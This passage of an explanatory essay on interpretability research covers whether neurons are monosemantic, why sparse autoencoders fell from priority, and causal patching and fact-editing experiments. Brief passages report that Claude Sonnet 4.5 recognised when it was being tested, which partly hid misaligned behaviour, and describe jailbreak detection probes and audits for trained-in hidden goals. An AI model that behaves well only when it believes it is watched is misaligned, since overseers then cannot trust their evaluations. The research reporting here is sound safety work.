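and devote some neurons to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both and may call them polysemantic, although two quantities fit into two dimensions without any overlap. A reader of the essay added that a neuron might track a concept the researcher doesn't know. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might see a neuron respond both to heat and to the mixing of two gases, and fail to recognise entropy. Even so, the essay's own view was that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the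 polysemanticity that researchers see.

### The classic examples reread

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of InceptionV1 that he had helped to publish. The evidence for superposition in *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. He and Olah had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of those neurons, from which later neurons would read it back out. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published case.

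He also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he believes it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

People can easily think of something two pictures share once they look for it, so a common shape is weak evidence by itself. Cammarata has better evidence from watching neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the polysemanticity that remains.

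Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were largely easy to interpret too. In a small network one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in a large one separate neurons covered specific cars. Under superposition, a network short of neurons would be expected to combine unrelated things in one neuron, and he did not see that. Because the architecture had changed, the experiment shows that a vision model of this size doesn't need tangled neurons, but not that the original InceptionV1 had none. His evidence about the original comes from retraining its unmodified architecture,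 where the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find had spread to related subjects.

His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have a negative activation as well as a positive one, and he counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. He estimates that

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
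- about 7% have two related jobs, and
- 2–4% are not yet understood.

These numbers aren't directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023. The model is different, the tools are better, and the 2023 test required a description to predict how strongly a neuron activated, which is harder than identifying its main function.

### Switching off the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, makes more definite claims. Cammarata is its last author. Tigges and colleagues studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They considered how neurons might be useless for interpretation and tested each possibility.

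The researchers tested whether neurons matter mostly through their weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass through the model, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

A neuron might also do so many different things that no short description would cover them. To check this, researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the cases that work the same way. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were truly polysemantic.

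Finally, descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which a judge model then used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since random text rarely has anything to do with, say, Colorado. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and substitute the activations that the judge predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence against the worry of Bolukbasi and colleagues, because a description that fitted only one collection of text would be a poor guide for writing new text.

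### What a neuron adds

Goodfire was not the first to come back to neurons. Months earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had questioned the belief that neurons make worse building blocks for circuits than the features of sparse autoencoders. The work came from Transluce, a research organisation, and Stanford University. They tested how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They kept the neurons with the highest attribution scores, set the rest to their average activation, and calculated

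faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is". M is the whole model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, as few as with sparse autoencoders.

They traced the poor reputation of neurons partly to a choice in earlier comparisons. Each layer of a transformer multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix to produce a shorter list of numbers, each of which mixes all the neurons in that layer. Earlier studies had used these numbers instead of the activations themselves. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with a better attribution method closed the rest of the gap.

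The same matrix also gives researchers a different way to decide what a neuron does. Each neuron has one fixed vector w. Whenever the neuron is active, it adds w, scaled by its activation a, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Researchers had mostly studied what makes neurons fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add, using the J-lens, a tool that expresses such vectors in words. One neuron in Llama fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases it adds "John", the name they share. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

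In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would not raise this figure. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and in most of those layers the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. When they tried to make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these were related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

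### Are the neurons really clean?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as "one thing". He gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one researcher might count as one thing and another as two. He considered leaving the number out, but early reviewers felt lost without it. The estimate also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one examines. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines and to other voyages. Cammarata's tool looked only at the preceding text, so it also reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron in cases where the next word turned out to be "boat". Errors of this kind make neurons seem to have more unrelated functions than they do, while a lenient judge makes them seem to have fewer, and one can't tell from the percentage alone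 which effect is larger.

The evidence that weak activations hardly matter is easier to check, because other people can run the same test. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous group called inneratom-ai ran it on 23 open models. They measured what share of a model's neurons must be kept on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. This share falls as models get bigger, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept goes up.

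| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

They also found that Goodfire's figure excludes some of the model's active neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons and one shared group is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, or 7.8%, and removed none from the shared group. When inneratom-ai included the shared group, it calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

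So the claim of sparsity holds up in a weaker form, but it is less clear what it implies for understanding a model. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single token would take 286,000 lines. The circuit that Arora and colleagues found is much smaller because it explains only the choice between two verb forms, with everything else held at its average.

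A second objection, raised by the blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), is that explanations have to work on unfamiliar inputs, because people wanted interpretability in order to anticipate unexpected behaviour. The blogger calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. An average over ordinary text could hide a failure on any of these. For instance, a 2.9% rise in loss might come from small errors everywhere or from large errors in a few rare situations.

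### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if individual neurons are clean, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and all of them add their vectors to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. That is 112 neurons for every dimension, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors argues that she expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons.

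Linsefors' main reason is noise. In the example with three features, ReLU removed the interference because only one feature was active. A network that both stored and computed everything in superposition would have interference at every step, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She adds that when Goodfire decomposed the weights of a language model with a method called VPD, it found fewer active components than there were neurons. Computing in superposition is possible in principle, since *Computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names this way. Linsefors' claim is about what large trained models do, and she presents it as her current belief.

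Superposition in the residual stream is enough to make a network hard to interpret. Suppose one neuron writes "car" along w₁, a later neuron reads "cat" along w₂, and the dot product of the two vectors is −0.5. This looks like a meaningful connection even if cars and cats never appear together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They expect the problem to remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features would still have to pass through the narrow residual stream. Researchers who had described every neuron correctly would therefore still have to work out which connections between them are meaningful.

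Their paper, which Anthropic published in August 2026, also stated as an accepted fact that neurons are polysemantic. Three months later, Anthropic published the posts by Shone and Dunlap on its blog. Researchers at the same company therefore disagree about neurons, though not necessarily about the residual stream.

### Critics and backers

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from praise for it as the most important AI paper of the year to dismissal. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* names three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models'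 internals, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

Potts made the remark about a hunch before the companion paper came out, and it is less fair now that there are ablations and tests of descriptions. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with more measurements of the same kind, because a list of what each neuron responds to describes a model's representations but little of its algorithm. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the new results are not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

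Money is also at stake. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Goodfire gains if people believe that models are easy to understand, and one of its backers is Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap did their work. These financial interests are a reason to give extra weight to replications on open models and to Arora and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion about circuits earlier and outside Anthropic.

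Neurons can be useful even before researchers agree on how cleanly each one represents a single concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, without labelled examples or extra training. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

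## Why did sparse autoencoders rise and then lose priority?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train only on the activations of another network. They use it to look for the overlapping directions along which, according to the superposition hypothesis, the other network stores its features. SAEs were among the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability in 2024, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

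### How a sparse autoencoder works

The toy network that stored "car", "cat" and "dog" in two numbers gave each feature a direction in the plane:

w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (−½, √3/2)  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Whoever built that network knew the directions, but an SAE receives only the pair of numbers for each input. It has to find a set of directions that lets it rebuild every pair by combining just a few of them. Mathematicians call such a set a dictionary, and they studied the problem of finding one, called dictionary learning, long before anyone applied it to language models.

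An SAE handles each activation x in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a code z, a list with one number for each direction in the dictionary: z = ReLU(Wx + b).
2. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its number in the code and adds up the results: x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ + c.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large codes, weighted by λ. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

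Suppose the dictionary already contains the three correct directions, with c = 0 and λ = 0.1. An input that shows only a car has the activation x = (1, 0). The table compares four possible codes for this activation.

| Code (car, cat, dog) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
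| 0.95, 0, 0 | (0.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

Without the penalty, the second code would be as good as the third, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. The penalty favours the code that uses only the car direction. It also makes 0.95 slightly better than the correct value of 1, so this kind of SAE tends to underestimate how strong a feature is.

The penalty can also be lower for the wrong dictionary. Suppose cars and cats usually appear together and the SAE has room for a fourth direction. It can learn w₁ + w₂ = (½, √3/2), which also has length 1, as a single "car and cat" entry. The penalty for using that entry is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for using the two correct ones. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features the network uses.

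Later variants mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs set a number in the code to 0 unless it reaches a learned threshold, and penalise the count of active numbers instead of their size. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest numbers. BatchTopK SAEs keep k per input on average, so some inputs can use more than others. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, partly to discourage merged entries.

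### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

Two groups applied SAEs to language models in 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) circulated a manuscript of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in 2023. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

Anthropic's group had first tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explained why using a one-neuron model and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. The model's loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one context, but ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Ordinary training therefore favors a polysemantic neuron even without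 superposition.

So they left the model as it was and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning methods partly because SAEs can handle that much data. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

Their most detailed evidence concerned a few learned features, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron was equivalent, since the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model that differed only in its random starting weights contained a feature whose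 activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature.

Bricken and colleagues had chosen these features because they were easy to check. But the rater's median score was 12 out of 14 for learned features and 0 for neurons, which suggested that the examples weren't rare exceptions.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether the method would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, to deception and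 to flattery. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these entries, because a model that represents lying does not necessarily lie.

Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature permanently turned up, which made it mention the bridge in every conversation. Within weeks, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million entries for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind soon released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

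These demonstrations showed that SAEs could find recognisable features in the largest models and that strengthening a feature could change what a model wrote. They didn't show that SAEs were better than simpler methods at either task. There was also no good measure of whether an SAE was working. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric but had not found a satisfactory one.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

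An SAE never rebuilds a large model's activations exactly. The reconstructions of Claude's activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Gao and colleagues expressed the missing part as lost training compute. They replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They then calculated that a model equally bad at predicting text could be trained with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

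Extra computation improves a language model's predictions slowly, so a modest loss of accuracy corresponds to a large share of the computation. This result therefore doesn't mean the SAE missed nine tenths of what GPT-4 knew. But the abilities that separate GPT-4 from a model trained with a tenth of the computation are probably among those people most want explained.

Researchers responded by building SAEs that made smaller errors at the same level of sparsity. Smith, Nanda and six others later wrote that DeepMind's team regretted spending much of 2024 on this work, because they could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant for anyone using the SAE.

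### Comparisons with simple baselines

In early 2025 three teams compared SAEs with simple alternatives on tasks with measurable results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used the automatically generated labels for Gemma Scope's entries to select 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and whether the method could steer the model to include the concept in its answers.

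One competitor was a steering vector, the difference between two averages:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average on texts without it)

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction w to its activations as it generates text. This method needs labelled examples, in this case 144 per concept, but the calculation is trivial. Steering with an SAE works the same way, except that the direction comes from the SAE's dictionary.

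A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The detection score is an AUC, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
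| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAEs lost to the difference of averages on both tasks. They steered better than linear probes did, but all the methods that add a fixed direction steered badly compared with asking the model to mention the concept. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the best entry, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Bad labels, not the dictionary, therefore caused many of the SAEs' detection failures, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that labels were part of the problem. Even with a well-chosen entry, an SAE was hardly better at detection than a program that counts words.

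In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on detection. They expected SAEs to have an advantage there because a probe limited to a few meaningful entries should be less easily misled by accidental patterns than one that can use every number in an activation. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and compared probes trained on up to 128 SAE entries with five standard methods trained directly on the activations.

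If a researcher tries enough SAEs, one will beat the baseline on any given task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore considered a researcher who picks the method that does best on validation data and only then sees the test result. Adding SAE probes to the available methods made the average test result slightly worse. Adding them made no meaningful difference when there were few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

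They also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another. For example, they trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English and tested it in another language. Logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE probe. The team's post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, described a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until somebody found a strong baseline.

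The third test was the most influential because it came from a team that had invested heavily in SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). They then tested the probes on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters.

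An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 entries could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Training linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had left out useful information.

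Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the result. The model may not treat "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it, or it may have such a concept that the SAE failed to learn. They were also no longer sure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. They wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but they were also concerned that researchers had found few tasks on which SAEs clearly beat other methods. They decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority "for the moment", and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

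The DeepMind and Kantamneni studies are not independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Wu and colleagues are a separate group at Stanford University, but they proposed a competing method.

### Random networks, random dictionaries and random seeds

Another criticism applied the logic of the sanity checks for saliency maps. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe their entries. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so an SAE can find entries that respond to particular words. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that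 an SAE has found anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Yet JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common. TopK SAEs recovered 43%, or 99.9% when every direction was equally common.

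They then trained SAEs on Gemma and Llama models with either the directions or the encoder restricted to random values. The table compares these SAEs with ordinary ones.

| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues have a strong case against the measures, which barely distinguish a restricted SAE from an ordinary one, but they haven't shown that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. In the restricted version that came closest to an ordinary SAE on reconstruction, each direction started at random but could move until its cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction could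 have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, far more than two random directions would have.

Paulo and Belrose found another problem in 2025 by training the same SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the learned features appeared in both SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had taken their Arabic-script match as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, but that was one hand-picked feature. If a model has more features than an SAE has room for, two SAEs could each learn a different subset of them, and neither would be a complete list of the model's concepts.

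### Did the critics go too far?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs because of its labels. They took topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and matched each tag to the SAE entry most reliably active on posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a suitable steering strength for each. With these entries, SAEs steered about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

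The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen used AxBench's published LoRA score instead of running LoRA on their own topics. Prompting also improved on the new topics, which suggests that they were easier and that LoRA might have improved too. Their method also requires labelled data, and not needing it was one of the main attractions of SAEs. But SAEs came much closer than before to matching prompting at getting the intended concept into the answers. This supports the narrower claim that many entries affect the model's output in the way a good label predicts.

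Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering deployed models with SAEs. They call such steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it useful in research for testing whether a label is right.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the rejection of SAEs an overcorrection, attributes part of the result on random networks to the language models that describe the entries, and expects those models to improve. The essay mainly argues that nobody will fully understand a language model without finding its concepts, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far at finding them. The evidence from neurons weakens this argument, since the circuit that Arora and colleagues traced needed no more neurons than SAE entries, and neurons don't require a second network.

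### What SAEs are still used for

The DeepMind team that gave SAEs lower priority had found one good use for them, which was spotting flaws in a dataset. When the team looked at which SAE entries best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by relying on punctuation. The team corrected this and similar flaws before comparing methods, which probably helped the linear probes as well. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe was most active. But nobody on the DeepMind team had thought to check for question marks before seeing the SAE entry.

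By December 2025 Smith, Nanda and their co-authors had generalised this into a rule of thumb that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study is better off collecting examples of it. Their cases of discovery include SAE entries that show whether a model recognises the person or thing it is asked about. In another case, auditors used SAEs to uncover a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, though searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

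Their example of a known target is Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which partly explains why it scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the most effective vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

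Researchers have also kept the basic idea of SAEs in transcoders, which approximate a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Anthropic still valued SAEs for safety research in June 2026, even though they leave many activations to interpret.

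## What did experiments on internal causes change?

Sparse autoencoders and descriptions of neurons deal with what a network represents, but they don't explain how it computes one representation from another. To learn the algorithm, researchers had to find out which internal parts cause which outputs. From about 2020 they increasingly did so by changing activations and rerunning the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues link this shift partly to the weaknesses of probes, and credit Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of single neurons and attention heads with making interventions popular. A transformer's attention layer has several attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens according to its own attention weights.

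The reasoning behind these experiments comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause but not without it. Researchers can rerun a network with one activation changed and everything else the same, whereas historians can't rerun a war without one of its causes.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of a language model carries the information needed to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" in three runs:

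1. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the result is 3.
2. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", and the result is −1.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but copies one activation from the clean run. The result is 2.

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If this restores 75% of the difference in output between the two runs, the copied activation carries much of the information that distinguishes the prompts. This doesn't mean that this part of the model is responsible for 75% of the difference, because several activations along the same path can each restore 75%.

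The result also depends on the corrupted input. Suppose the pixel network's clean input is the symmetric row 1001 and its corrupted input is 1000. Copying the first hidden neuron's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the output completely, while copying the second neuron's activation doesn't restore it at all. If the corrupted input is 0001, the results are reversed. A researcher who tried only 1000 would wrongly conclude that the second neuron plays no part in detecting symmetry.

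### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such interventions to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small gave it a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the difference averaged 3.56.

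They worked backwards from the output, first looking for heads that affect it directly and then for heads that affect those. The result was a circuit of 26 heads. Unlike the circuits of neurons in InceptionV1, it consists of whole attention heads, and its main groups carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) turn the attention of later heads away from the repeated name.
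3. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions separately. For example, they calculated what each of the three name mover heads would add to the output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers then tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences containing three different names. The score difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left the model's other main components, the MLP layers that contain its neurons, untouched, so the 87% measures the circuit's 26 heads working together with those layers.

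A smaller circuit came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1, but it omitted heads that the model uses. A match in performance is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a deliberate search for bad cases found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, a difference almost as large as the original score.

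The circuit suggested a weakness in the model. GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

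### Where a model stores a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In their version of patching, called causal tracing, the corrupted run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The third run restores the original activation at one token and one layer.

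Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

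They tested this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats one matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table that turns a key k, which stands for the Space Needle, into a value that contains facts about it. To replace that value with v′, which contains "Paris", one can use

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′, and any input perpendicular to k gives the same result as before. ROME refines this formula to reduce interference with other stored facts. On a standard test, 99.8% of its edits produced the new answer.

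*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural inference from this success, that causal tracing had found the right place. It checked whether edits worked better where tracing located the fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of an edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

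ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. When they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Causal tracing shows where a fact passes through the model, but not where the fact can be changed. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. The researchers therefore did not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Their result does refute the common argument that researchers have located a behaviour correctly if they can change it by editing that location.

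### Patches that open a dormant path

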